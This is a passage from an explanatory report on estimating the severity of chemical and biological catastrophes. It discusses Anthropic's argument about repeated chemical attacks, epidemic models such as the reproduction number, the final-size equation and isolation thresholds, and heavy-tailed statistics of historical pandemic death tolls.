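Clauset and colleagues caution that the data are sparse and that the Tokyo figure is too high. It probably includes many people who went to hospital out of worry but had not been poisoned. The average depends too heavily on this doubtful figure to support a forecast.

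### Would a catastrophe need many attacks?

If the harm from each attack is limited, an attacker who wants to cause a catastrophe may have to strike many times. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses this argument to rank chemical weapons below biological ones. Anthropic believes that chemical attacks would probably reach catastrophic levels only through "numerous smaller attacks", which would give the authorities chances to detect the attackers first. For now, the company prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic.

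Anthropic gives no numbers for this argument, but suppose that a catastrophe means 10,000 deaths and that each attack kills 200 people, as in the earlier example. The attackers would need 50 attacks. If the police have a 10 percent chance of stopping them after each one, the chance that they complete all 50 is 0.9^49, or about 0.6 percent. On average they would manage about 10 attacks and kill about 2,000 people, a terrible toll but well short of 10,000.

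The result depends heavily on the chance of detection. If the police have a 1 percent chance of stopping the attackers each time, the attackers have about a 61 percent chance of completing all 50 attacks.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that carried out the Tokyo attack, is the best real test of this argument, and the result is mixed. Nine months earlier, in June 1994, the cult had released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, the last of whom died in 2008, and harming more than 500 others. The argument relies on this kind of warning, but the police at first suspected a local resident, and the cult was free to attack again. After the Tokyo attack, the police raided its premises within days and arrested its leader within two months. Detection ended the attacks long before they reached a catastrophic scale, but only after the second one.

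The authorities can notice an attack long before they find the attacker. They knew about the anthrax letters within weeks, but the investigation took more than eight years to conclude. The argument also assumes that the attacks are spread out in time. The database that Clauset and colleagues used lists the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three separate events, in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania, but they all took place on one morning. The police had no chance to learn from the first before the others began, although there had been chances to discover the plot during the months of preparation.

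If attack sizes have a heavy tail, 10,000 deaths are also unlikely to come from fifty equal attacks, because one very large attack could account for most of the total. Extending the curve for all weapons to 10,000 deaths gives about a 5 percent chance of at least one attack that large in about 38 years, the length of the original record. This is an extrapolation, since no attack in the data was nearly that large, but it means that the statistics alone do not rule out a catastrophe in a single attack. Anthropic's argument therefore has to rest on physical limits to what one chemical attack by a small group could do.

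Those limits do not apply to every contained weapon. A single bomb at Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people, 14 times the 10,000 in the example. Anthropic does not apply the argument to nuclear weapons. It leaves nuclear and radiological threats out of its analysis because access to materials holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge does, so an AI model would make less difference. This reason concerns likelihood and does not make a nuclear attack any less severe.

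A single release of toxic chemicals can also kill thousands of people, as the leak at Bhopal did. Higher estimates put the deaths there above 10,000. Most industrial disasters are more limited. The 2020 explosion at the port of Beirut, for example, killed about 220 people. The Bhopal plant already held a large stock of dangerous material, which a small group that had to make its own weapon would not have. Bhopal therefore does not refute Anthropic's argument about such groups, but it shows that the argument does not apply to chemicals in general.

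The argument is also weaker for governments. Chemical weapons killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, over several years and many attacks. This supports the view that large death tolls from chemical weapons require repeated attacks. But the armies had no need to hide, so detection did not stop them.

The argument, which holds only for small groups acting in secret, also applies to some biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition of the company's report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls both a chemical attack and a biological attack that does not sustain itself "terrible but a much smaller threat" than a pandemic. Someone who wanted to kill 10,000 people with anthrax letters like those of 2001 would have to repeat the attack, just as someone using a chemical weapon would.

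Anthropic gives a single rating for the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons, whether contained or contagious. It rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February and "low, but still not negligible" by September. Because the rating covers both kinds of weapon, readers cannot tell from the change whether Anthropic now thinks differently about chemical attacks.

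## Estimating the harm of an agent that spreads

The formula for a contained attack, which gave 200 deaths in the earlier example, badly underestimates deaths when a disease passes from person to person. Suppose a release infects 10 people with a disease that kills 0.5 percent of those who catch it. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.05 deaths, which is right only if none of the 10 infects anybody else. In a country of 100 million people, the same 10 cases could lead to about 400,000 deaths. The assessor therefore needs a model of how many people the disease will eventually infect.

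### The reproduction number and the generation interval

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. Epidemiologists write R0 for its value when nobody is immune or has taken precautions. Immunity and precautions then reduce R to a lower value, the effective reproduction number, and the outbreak shrinks once this is below 1.

R depends on how people live as well as on the disease. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, list three main ingredients, which in the simplest case multiply together:

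R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

If an infected person meets 10 people a day, has a 2 percent chance of infecting each of them and stays infectious for 5 days, R is 10 × 0.02 × 5, or 1. In a town where people meet 12 others a day, the same disease has an R of 1.2.

R does not measure how ill a disease makes people, or how fast it spreads. Speed also depends on the generation interval, the average time between one person's infection and the infections which that person causes. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give an approximate formula for the time a growing outbreak takes to double:

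Doubling time ≈ 0.69 × generation interval ÷ (R − 1)

With a generation interval of 5 days, an outbreak doubles about every 3.5 days if R is 2, but only about every 35 days if R is 1.1. A disease with an R of 2 and a generation interval of 50 days would also take about 35 days to double. Without intervention, it would eventually infect as many people as the faster disease with the same R, but officials would have ten times as long to stop it.

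### Why many outbreaks die out

If R is below 1, every outbreak ends by itself. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which people catch mainly from camels or in hospitals, has repeatedly infected people without starting a sustained epidemic. ECDC's *Geographical distribution of confirmed cases of MERS-CoV by reporting country* (2026), a count by the European Union's disease-control agency, lists 2,649 confirmed cases between April 2012 and August 2026, of which 960, more than a third, were fatal. The COVID-19 pandemic killed more people than that in an average hour of 2021, based on WHO's estimate of excess deaths.

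An outbreak can also end early when R is above 1, because R is an average. The first patient might live alone or stay in bed for the whole infectious period and infect nobody, which would end the outbreak.

Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, simulated how the COVID-19 virus might have spread from a single case in Wuhan. They chose the settings to match the growth of the real epidemic before any countermeasures. The virus still died out in 70.3 percent of the simulations, typically after infecting only one person. Half of these failed outbreaks were over by day 8, and none infected more than 44 people. When the simulated people had half as many contacts, as they might in a rural area, 94.5 percent of outbreaks died out.

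The chance that an outbreak dies out depends on how evenly infected people spread the disease. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005) showed that an average such as R can hide large differences between individuals. In the 2003 SARS epidemic, for example, a few people infected unusually many others. If R stays the same but a few people do most of the spreading, outbreaks die out more often, but those that survive tend to grow explosively at first.

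COVID-19 spread in this uneven way. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, an early analysis, suggested that about 10 percent of infected people caused 80 percent of further infections. According to a review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies*, 21 of 26 studies found significant unevenness, but estimates of the share of people responsible for 80 percent of infections ranged from 1 to 38 percent.

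The effect on take-off, the point at which an introduced infection becomes a sustained epidemic, is large. Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, compare two standard patterns. In the even pattern, the number of people each case infects varies only by ordinary chance (a Poisson distribution). In the uneven pattern, a few cases infect many people and most infect nobody (a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion parameter of 0.16). With an R of 2, about 14 percent of cases infect nobody in the even pattern, compared with 66 percent in the uneven one. Calculating the chance of take-off for both patterns gives:

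| R | One first case, even | One first case, uneven | Ten first cases, even | Ten first cases, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% | 86% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 10% | Over 99% | 66% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | Over 99% | 83% |

Pekar and colleagues found the opposite effect. When they removed the highly connected people from their simulations but kept the same average number of contacts, the share of outbreaks that died out rose from 70.3 to 83.7 percent. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* makes a distinction that probably explains this result. Some people spread a disease widely because they meet many others, while some are simply more infectious. Those who meet many others are also more likely to catch the disease, so a new outbreak soon reaches one of them and grows faster. Someone who is only more infectious is no more likely than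 anyone else to catch it. Uneven transmission can therefore help or hinder an outbreak, depending on what makes it uneven.

An assessor should treat the chance that an outbreak takes off, including after a deliberate release, as part of likelihood, and judge severity by the size of the epidemic that would follow.

### How large an unchecked epidemic becomes

A growing epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect. In 1927, William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick showed how to calculate the total number of people infected by the time it ends. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, nobody is immune at the start, people who recover cannot catch the disease again, and nobody changes their behaviour.

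*Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* contains a short derivation that follows one person through the whole epidemic. Let N be the population size and z the share of people who eventually catch the disease.

1. By the end, zN people have been infectious.
2. Each of them would infect R people if everyone else could still catch the disease, so each has an R/N chance of infecting the person in question.
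3. Over the whole epidemic, that person therefore faces zN × R/N, or Rz, infectious contacts on average.
4. If these contacts occur independently, the chance of having none at all is exp(−Rz), which means the number 2.718 raised to the power −Rz.
5. Everyone is in the same position, so exp(−Rz) is also the share of the population that escapes. That share is 1 − z.

Rearranging gives the final-size equation:

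z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Because z is on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value for z and correct it repeatedly. For an R of 2, a guess of 0.5 on the right-hand side gives 0.63. Putting 0.63 back in gives 0.72, repeating the step gives 0.76, and the answer settles at about 0.80. An unchecked epidemic with an R of 2 therefore infects about 80 percent of the population.

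The equation contains neither the generation interval nor the number of first cases. *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, presents the same relation for a much more general model, in which people can stay infectious for any length of time and pass through several stages of illness. The equation therefore applies more widely than its simple assumptions suggest, provided that people's behaviour stays the same.

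When R is below 1, the only solution is z = 0, because the outbreak is too small to count as a share of a large population. The total number of infections is then the sum of the shrinking rounds of infection. With 10 first cases and an R of 0.9, the total is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100 people.

### A hypothetical country of 100 million

The following table shows the results of these calculations for a population of 100 million with 10 initial cases, where 0.5 percent of infected people die. The results for R above 1 are for an outbreak that takes off and that nobody tries to stop.

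| R | People infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 17.6 million | 88,000 |
| 1.5 | 58.3 million | 291,000 |
| 2 | 79.7 million | 398,000 |
| 3 | 94.0 million | 470,000 |

Increasing R from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies the number of deaths by about 176,000. Increasing it from 1.1 to 2 multiplies deaths by only 4.5, and increasing it from 2 to 3 raises them by less than a fifth. The most important question is therefore whether R is above 1. If it is well above 1, the share of infected people who die matters more than the exact value of R, because doubling that share doubles deaths.

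Doubling the first cases from 10 to 20 barely changes the totals for an epidemic that takes off. Roberts and colleagues give a formula for how many further infections one additional case causes, after leaving out people who would have caught the disease from somebody else anyway:

Further infections = R(1 − z) ÷ (1 − R(1 − z))

For an R of 1.1, this gives about 9.7 further infections per additional case. Ten more first cases would therefore add about 100 infections to the 17.6 million and about half a death to the 88,000. For an R of 2, each additional case leads to only 0.7 further infections, because nearly everyone that person could infect also meets several other infectious people.

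The number of first cases matters more when R is below 1 or only slightly above it. If R is 0.9, doubling the first cases doubles the total to 200 infections and one death, as it would in a contained attack. If R is slightly above 1, more first cases make take-off more likely. With an R of 1.1 and uneven spreading, doubling the first cases raises the chance of take-off from 23 to 41 percent.

At 23 percent, the expected toll is about 20,000 deaths, but an actual outbreak would probably kill either nobody or about 88,000 people.

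### How behaviour, vaccines and geography change the total

Populations respond to a deadly epidemic. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, CDC's *Questions and Answers* on its new forecast projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones. The forecast assumed no additional interventions and no change in behaviour. It implied about 226,000 cases in Liberia alone by 27 December 2014, but Liberia had reported 8,012 by then, according to CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015).

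In a later *Questions and Answers* (2015), CDC attributed the change to new treatment units, home-care kits, community education and altered behaviour. The September forecast described what would happen without a response, so it was not necessarily wrong, and it may have encouraged governments to act. But as an estimate of the actual toll in Liberia, it was too high by a factor of 28. The initial estimate for Sierra Leone was too low, at about 7,600 cases, compared with 9,409 reported by late December.

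The derivation of the final-size equation also fails when people change their behaviour during the epidemic. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* explains that the equation assumes every infectious person has the same chance of infecting someone who can still catch the disease. If people become cautious as cases rise, someone infectious in the first week is more likely to infect such a person than someone infectious at the peak. The assessor then has to simulate the epidemic over time, with assumptions about when people become cautious and when they relax.

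Even a response that only slows an epidemic can save many lives. With an R of 2, cases begin to fall once half the population is immune, because each infected person then infects only one other. But so many people are infectious by then that the unchecked epidemic goes on to infect another 30 percent of the population. In the hypothetical country, those later infections account for about 148,000 of the 398,000 deaths. Reducing the number of infectious people around the peak could prevent many of them. Slowing the epidemic also helps keep hospitals from becoming overcrowded. The 0.5 percent death rate applies when patients can get care, and deaths would double if overcrowding raised the rate to 1 percent.

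A vaccine can stop the epidemic from growing. If a share v of the population is immune beforehand, each case infects R(1 − v) people instead of R. That number is below 1 when v is greater than 1 − 1/R, a threshold that *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* also derives. For an R of 2, half the population must be immune. Immunity below the threshold still reduces deaths. If 40 percent of the hypothetical country were fully immune, each case would infect 1.2 people, and an unchecked epidemic would kill about 94,000 people instead of 398,000. A vaccine that arrived after the peak would save far fewer lives.

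Geography complicates the calculation because people mostly meet others who live near them. Suppose that half of the hypothetical country lives in cities where R is 1.5, the other half lives in villages where R is 0.4, and the two groups rarely meet. An epidemic could spread through the cities and kill about 146,000 people, whereas a calculation using the average R of 0.95 would predict that 10 first cases lead to about 200 infections and one death. An assessor should therefore look for any large group in which R is above 1 before concluding that a disease will die out.

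The same problem arises within cities, where people with low incomes may be unable to stay at home. Uncontrolled spread in one region can also restart outbreaks in others, according to *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a review by epidemiologists who met to compare experiences from several countries. A country that controls its own outbreak may therefore still face new ones until its neighbours control theirs.

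### Which outbreaks isolation can stop

Fraser and colleagues asked when separating the sick from the healthy is enough to end an outbreak without vaccines or drugs. The answer depends on R and on θ (theta), the share of infections that people cause before they have symptoms or without ever having any.

Suppose that everyone goes into isolation as soon as they fall ill. Each person has by then infected Rθ others, so the outbreak shrinks only if Rθ is below 1, or equivalently:

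θ < 1/R

For an R of 2, perfect isolation works if fewer than half of infections happen before symptoms, but for an R of 4, the share must be below a quarter.

Isolation is never perfect. If it prevents only a share e of the infections that people would cause once they were ill, the effective reproduction number becomes:

R × (1 − e + eθ)

With an R of 2 and a θ of 0.4, perfect isolation lowers the effective reproduction number to 0.8, and 90 percent effectiveness lowers it to 0.92. At 75 percent, it is 1.1, and the epidemic grows. In the hypothetical country, 90 percent effectiveness results in fewer than one expected death, while 75 percent results in about 88,000 deaths if the outbreak takes off. Isolating millions of patients would be impossible in practice, so effectiveness would probably fall further as cases rose.

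Fraser and colleagues estimated that at most 11 percent of SARS infections happened before the person spreading the virus had symptoms. Even with an R of 4, perfect isolation of people with symptoms would have reduced the effective number to 0.44. Health services ended the SARS epidemic after about 800 deaths. For pandemic influenza, Fraser and colleagues estimated that 30 to 50 percent of infections happen before symptoms, and their model predicted that it would be very hard to control even with 90 percent effective quarantine and contact tracing. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that COVID-19 was harder to contain than SARS because a substantial share of COVID-19 infections come from people without symptoms.

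Contact tracing, which means finding and quarantining the people a patient may have infected, helps when isolation alone falls short. Where isolation was more than 90 percent effective, Fraser and colleagues found that tracing could reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four. These calculations are a best case because they assume isolation without delay. A delay has the same effect as a higher θ. In the example with an R of 2, a delay that raised the share of infections before isolation from 40 to 55 percent would bring the effective reproduction number to 1.1, even if isolation were otherwise perfect.

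Late detection can make a controllable disease unmanageable. Pekar and colleagues estimated that only about nine people had caught the COVID-19 virus by 1 December 2019, and saw no sign of a rise in hospital admissions until mid-to-late December. By the start of January, about 1,000 people in Wuhan had caught it. If an outbreak doubles every 3.5 days, a two-week delay means 16 times as many patients whose contacts must be traced.

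*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, a simulation study, shows how much containment can depend on early detection. With a planned response, the chance of an epidemic was below 10 percent when R0 was below 1.5. Most of the remaining risk came from undetected outbreaks. When officials detected an escape in time, they contained it in nearly every simulation, usually after three infections. The result depends on demanding assumptions, including closing 90 percent of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks.

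The harm caused by a late response is difficult to measure, as Britain's experience in 2020 shows. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 (48 percent) fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as fact.

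Nobody can observe what would have happened with an earlier lockdown, so the exact figure needs a wide margin of error, but the direction of the effect is much easier to defend. If cases were doubling every 3.5 days, the same measures a week earlier would have begun when the epidemic was a quarter of the size, which suggests a reduction of about 75 percent. The inquiry's figure is lower, perhaps because voluntary precautions and official advice had already begun to slow the spread before the lockdown became mandatory on 23 March.

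Willingness to follow the rules also varies. Thompson and colleagues note that South Korea reduced transmission early in the COVID-19 pandemic because people accepted mass testing and contact tracing, while Italy and the UK needed stricter measures. The same disease, with the same R0 and θ, can therefore be controlled in one country but not in another. For a self-propagating agent, severity depends largely on R and the response, and much less on the size of the release.

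### Why nobody can reliably predict R

R is hard to estimate even for familiar diseases. Textbooks often give measles an R0 of 12 to 18, but Delamater and colleagues trace those figures to data from the United States between 1912 and 1928 and from England and Wales between 1944 and 1979. People now live, travel and go to school differently than they did then. A 2017 review cited in the same paper found feasible estimates of measles R0 ranging from 3.7 to 203.3.

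This range reflects both real differences between places and differences between methods. *The Failure of R0* points out that researchers rarely observe an infected person entering a population with no immunity, so they calculate R0 indirectly. Few of the methods agree with each other, and few produce the average number of people infected by one case, which is what R0 is supposed to mean.

For a new disease, even data from a growing epidemic may leave R uncertain. An early analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks outside China estimated R0 together with how unevenly infected people spread the virus, and could narrow R0 only to between 1.4 and 12. Other evidence at the time favoured 2 to 3. R can also change during an epidemic, as it did when the more transmissible Alpha variant caused a surge of COVID-19 cases in the UK.

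Before a disease has spread among people, there are no chains of human infection to measure. Evidence from animals is only a rough guide, because R in people also depends on human immunity and on whom people meet. The H5N1 bird flu virus has spread among American dairy cattle, and 75 people in the United States caught H5 bird flu between 2024 and 20 November 2026, according to Europa Press' *EEUU notifica la primera muerte en el mundo por gripe aviar* (2026). Investigators found no spread from person to person there, and no sustained spread among people anywhere else. So far, these cases suggest an R in people well below 1, which nobody could have inferred from the virus's spread in cattle. The World Health Organization warns that its assessment could change.

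False precision is easiest to see when R is close to 1. In the hypothetical country, an R of 1.05 gives 46,851 deaths and an R of 0.95 gives one, but nobody can predict R to within 0.1 for a disease that has never spread among people. Using the middle of a range does not help. If R could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5, the midpoint of 1.2 gives about 157,000 deaths, even though the outbreak might fade after about 100 cases.

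Other warning signs are a single value of R with no range, a value borrowed from another country or decade, and a death toll reported without stating the assumed response. It is more honest to calculate the toll for several values of R, with and without a response, and report the results side by side. For the hypothetical country, the results would range from fewer than one death to several hundred thousand.

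## Estimating the chance of extreme outcomes from past events

To combine a range of possible death tolls with a likelihood, an assessor needs to know how probable each part of the range is. Since nobody can predict R for a new disease, assessors usually look at how large past epidemics became. Most were small, but the average toll depends so heavily on the few very large ones that a single assumption about the worst possible epidemic can change the average severalfold.

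### Exceedance curves and the tail index

An exceedance curve plots the probability that harm exceeds each given size. To draw one from a record of 100 epidemics, an assessor sorts them by death toll. If 30 of them killed more than 100,000 people and 5 killed more than 1 million, the curve passes through 30 percent at 100,000 deaths and 5 percent at 1 million.

The same kind of curve can show the chance of exceeding each toll in a given year. Insurers often divide 1 by this chance to get a return time, so a toll with a 1 percent chance each year has a return time of 100 years. The name is misleading, because a "100-year" pandemic is just as likely in the year after the last one as in any other year, and it has about a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a century.

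The far end of an exceedance curve often follows a power law:

P(more than x deaths) = (L ÷ x)^α

Here L is the floor, the smallest toll that the curve covers, and α (alpha) is the tail index, which sets how quickly large events become rarer. Events that kill ten times as many people are 100 times rarer with a tail index of 2 but only about 3 times rarer with an index of 0.5, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. Some authors report ξ (xi), which is 1 ÷ α and so rises as the tail gets heavier.

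Heavy tails, in which rare and very large events dominate the total, are most extreme when the index is 1 or less. Suppose that epidemics killing about 10 million people are 3 times rarer than those killing about 1 million. Because each kills 10 times as many people, the larger epidemics contribute about 3 times as much to the average. If the pattern continues, epidemics killing about 100 million contribute about 3 times as much again, and the average is infinite unless there is a maximum size. Most published curves for epidemics have an index below 1. The curve for terrorist attacks has an index of about 1.38, so contributions shrink as attacks get larger and the average is finite.

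An epidemic's toll can have a heavy tail even if nothing about its growth looks extreme. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) points out that death tolls can vary enormously even when growth rates stay within a fairly narrow range, because the toll depends exponentially on the growth rate. Repeated doubling has a similar effect. Suppose an epidemic has killed 10,000 people and has a 70 percent chance of doubling its toll before it ends, then a 70 percent chance of doubling it again, and so on. It has a 49 percent chance of reaching 40,000 deaths and about a 3 percent chance of reaching 10 million. This process produces a power law with a tail index of about 0.5.

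### How a cap changes the average

If the floor is 10,000 deaths and the tail index is exactly 0.5, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is the square root of 10,000 ÷ x, which is 10 percent for 1 million deaths and 1 percent for 100 million. Half of all epidemics would kill fewer than 40,000 people, but the average death toll would be infinite.

No real epidemic can kill an infinite number of people, so the assessor has to choose a cap, H. The simplest method is to discard every outcome above the cap and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Multiplying each toll by its probability and adding the results gives:

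Mean = √L × (√H − √L) ÷ (1 − √(L ÷ H)) = √(L × H)

The mean is therefore the square root of the product of the floor and the cap. Another method keeps the probability above the cap and assigns those outcomes exactly the capped toll, which nearly doubles the mean.

| Cap | Median deaths | Mean, discarding outcomes above the cap | Mean, counting them at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37,600 | 316,000 | 622,000 |
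| 100 million | 39,200 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 1 billion | 39,700 | 3.2 million | 6.3 million |

The medians in the table are for the first method. Raising the cap from 10 million to 1 billion increases the median by only 6 percent but the mean tenfold, so an assessor's estimate of the mean depends mostly on the choice of cap.

If deaths per epidemic are capped at 100 million, only about 2 percent of epidemics kill more than 10 million people, but they account for 69 percent of the mean death toll. There is about a 64 percent chance that a record of 20 epidemics would include none that large, and its average would then be much too low.

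The floor affects the mean as much as the cap does. Counting only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people would multiply each mean in the third column by about 3.2. Two studies of the same history can therefore report very different averages if one leaves out small epidemics.

### Four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed record, covering 476 epidemics since 1600. It estimates separately how large epidemics tend to be and how often they occur. Very large epidemics are so rare that their sizes can only be studied over centuries. The frequency of epidemics changes over time, so recent decades are a better guide to how often they occur.

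They measured each epidemic by its intensity, the number of deaths per year for every 1,000 people in the world. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, which killed about 32 million people by the estimate they used, had an intensity of 5.7. At today's world population, the same intensity would mean about 45 million deaths a year.

Marani and colleagues studied the intensity of epidemics using 395 outbreaks between 1600 and 1945. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease and excluded epidemics that were ongoing or that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. They had death tolls and durations for 182 epidemics. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and the remaining 105 had no recorded toll. The resulting curve has a tail index of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times rarer. When they randomly changed every recorded intensity by up to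 50 percent, the curve kept much the same shape.

They then combined this curve with the number of epidemics between 2000 and 2019, counting seven of those 20 years as having a detectable epidemic. The curve gives a new epidemic roughly a 0.35 percent chance of matching the intensity of 1918. Multiplying this by 7 ÷ 20 gives about 0.12 percent a year, or once in about 800 years, close to the published figure of 879 years.

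*Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) revised the published return times. The original paper, which people still quote, made extreme epidemics look more than twice as frequent as the corrected figures do.

| Event | Intensity | Original return time | Corrected return time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, from deaths reported in its first 72 weeks | 0.33 | 59 years | 129 years |
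| COVID-19 if nobody had tried to slow it | 2.63 | 209 years | 523 years |
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 879 years |

The original summary also put the chance of experiencing a pandemic "similar to COVID-19" in one's lifetime at about 38 percent. That figure still appears at the front of the corrected version, although the corrected calculation gives 17 percent. Both figures are for the event in the second row, which is eight times as deadly as the event in the first. For a pandemic of the first row's intensity, the corrected return time implies a 54 percent chance over 100 years.

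That intensity is probably too low because it is based on reported deaths. Using the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 would roughly double the intensity and lengthen the return time to around 200 years.

Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as the one in 1918 has a return time of 730 to 1,081 years. The range reflects errors in the historical death tolls, but the recent frequency of epidemics is also uncertain. Seven epidemics in 20 years is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 3 to 14 over that period, and this uncertainty alone could double or halve the return time. Marani and colleagues also estimate that the yearly chance of such a pandemic has varied from 0.11 to 0.89 percent since 1600. If new diseases emerged three times as often as now, the return time would fall to about 292 years.

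A power law becomes less trustworthy the further it extends beyond the data. In a conference abstract from before the correction, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur on average more than once every 12,000 years if vaccines or treatments took a year to arrive. Killing half the world's population in a year would require nearly 90 times the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, the most extreme event in their record, and the record does not show whether the power law holds that far.

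### A dispute over the shape of the tail

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC onward, that each killed more than 1,000 people. It counts total deaths instead of deaths per year. The median toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death killed 137.5 million people, about 39 percent of all the deaths, and the three deadliest epidemics together account for nearly three-quarters.

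Cirillo and Taleb's curve for epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people has a tail index of about 0.62, which implies an infinite mean. No disease can kill more people than are alive, so they set the world's population, 7.7 billion, as the upper limit. They stretched the scale of death tolls so that this limit became infinite, fitted the curve on the stretched scale, and converted the results back. This gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above 200,000, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. For all 72 epidemics, the estimated mean was 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the record. The estimates are higher because the curve would produce more enormous epidemics, on average, than the record contains.

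Cirillo and Taleb tested the result by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20 percent, and by randomly leaving out up to seven epidemics. The tail index consistently stayed below 1. These tests deal with errors and gaps in the record, but the small number of large epidemics is a bigger problem. Only about 25 of the 72 epidemics killed more than 200,000 people. Their reported standard error is compatible with a tail index from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the data alone cannot show whether it is below 1. They acknowledge that the mean could turn out to be finite with more data.

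Corral's reply, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), showed that a log-normal curve fits the same 72 epidemics about as well as a power law. On a log-normal curve, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Events become rarer at an increasing rate as they get larger, so the mean is always finite. Epidemics that Corral simulated from a log-normal curve looked much like the real ones on the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law.

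A power law fit the data as well as the log-normal curve only for the 21 largest epidemics, which each killed more than about 350,000 people. The power law's index also rose when Corral raised the minimum death toll, as it would if the true curve were log-normal.

This weakens the case for an infinite mean, but a finite mean can still be very large. The log-normal curve that Corral fitted implies an average of about 25 million deaths, five times the historical average. More than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. Even if deaths are capped at the world's population, the average is about 11 million. An assessor who switched to a log-normal curve would therefore still have to choose a cap.

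Cirillo and Taleb conclude that planners should prepare for extremes rather than averages, as Dutch engineers do when they build sea dykes. This is good advice whichever curve is right. They also argue that nobody should use epidemiological models like those in the previous section for precautionary risk management. This goes too far, because past death tolls cannot show whether isolation or a vaccine would stop the next epidemic.

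### Simulated pandemics and insurers' models

Influenza shows how thin the record can be for one disease. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, list seven influenza pandemics since 1700 with usable estimates of deaths. Six of them killed between 3 and 8 people per 10,000 worldwide, while the 1918 pandemic killed between 110 and 270. They divided future pandemics into two bands:

| Band | Chance per year | Average deaths per 10,000 people | Expected deaths per 10,000 people per year |
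|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately severe | 2.0% | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Severe | 1.6% | 58 | 0.93 |

The total of 0.98 per 10,000 is about 720,000 expected deaths a year at the 2015 world population. An average pandemic across the two bands kills about 20 million people. An earlier version, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2016), attributes about 95 percent of the expected cost to pandemics that kill more than 7 million people.

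Because history contains only one severe influenza pandemic, Fan and colleagues based that band on a model that AIR Worldwide had built for insurers. Insurers often estimate the risk of rare disasters by simulating many thousands of imaginary years. For each year, a computer program randomly determines whether a pandemic starts, how easily the disease spreads, how deadly it is and how well countries respond, then calculates the deaths. The resulting list of disasters is called an event catalogue. If 100 out of 100,000 simulated years contain a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people, the yearly chance of exceeding that toll is 0.1 percent. Repeating the count for other tolls gives the whole exceedance curve.

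A simulated catalogue can take account of modern hospitals and air travel, unlike a record of seventeenth-century plagues. But simulating more years only reduces random variation in the results, and does not correct a wrong assumption about how deadly a disease could be. Outsiders often cannot check these assumptions. Fan and colleagues used partial results for the United States because no full exceedance curve was public.

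The AIR model gives a return time of 100 to 200 years for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, while Marani and colleagues estimate 879 years. The estimates differ partly because they are for events of different sizes. In the AIR model, the 1918 virus would kill 21 to 33 million people today, a smaller share of the population than it killed at the time.

Fan and colleagues also compared a heavy-tailed curve with a thin-tailed exponential one, after adjusting both to give the same expected harm from severe pandemics. For a repeat of 1918, the curves gave similar return times of 175 and 150 years. For a pandemic with perhaps 100 million deaths, the heavy-tailed curve gave 875 years, close to the AIR model's 1,000, while the exponential curve gave 27 million. Agreement about a pandemic like 1918 is therefore almost no evidence that two models agree on a larger one.

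### Capping the tail at the worst known event

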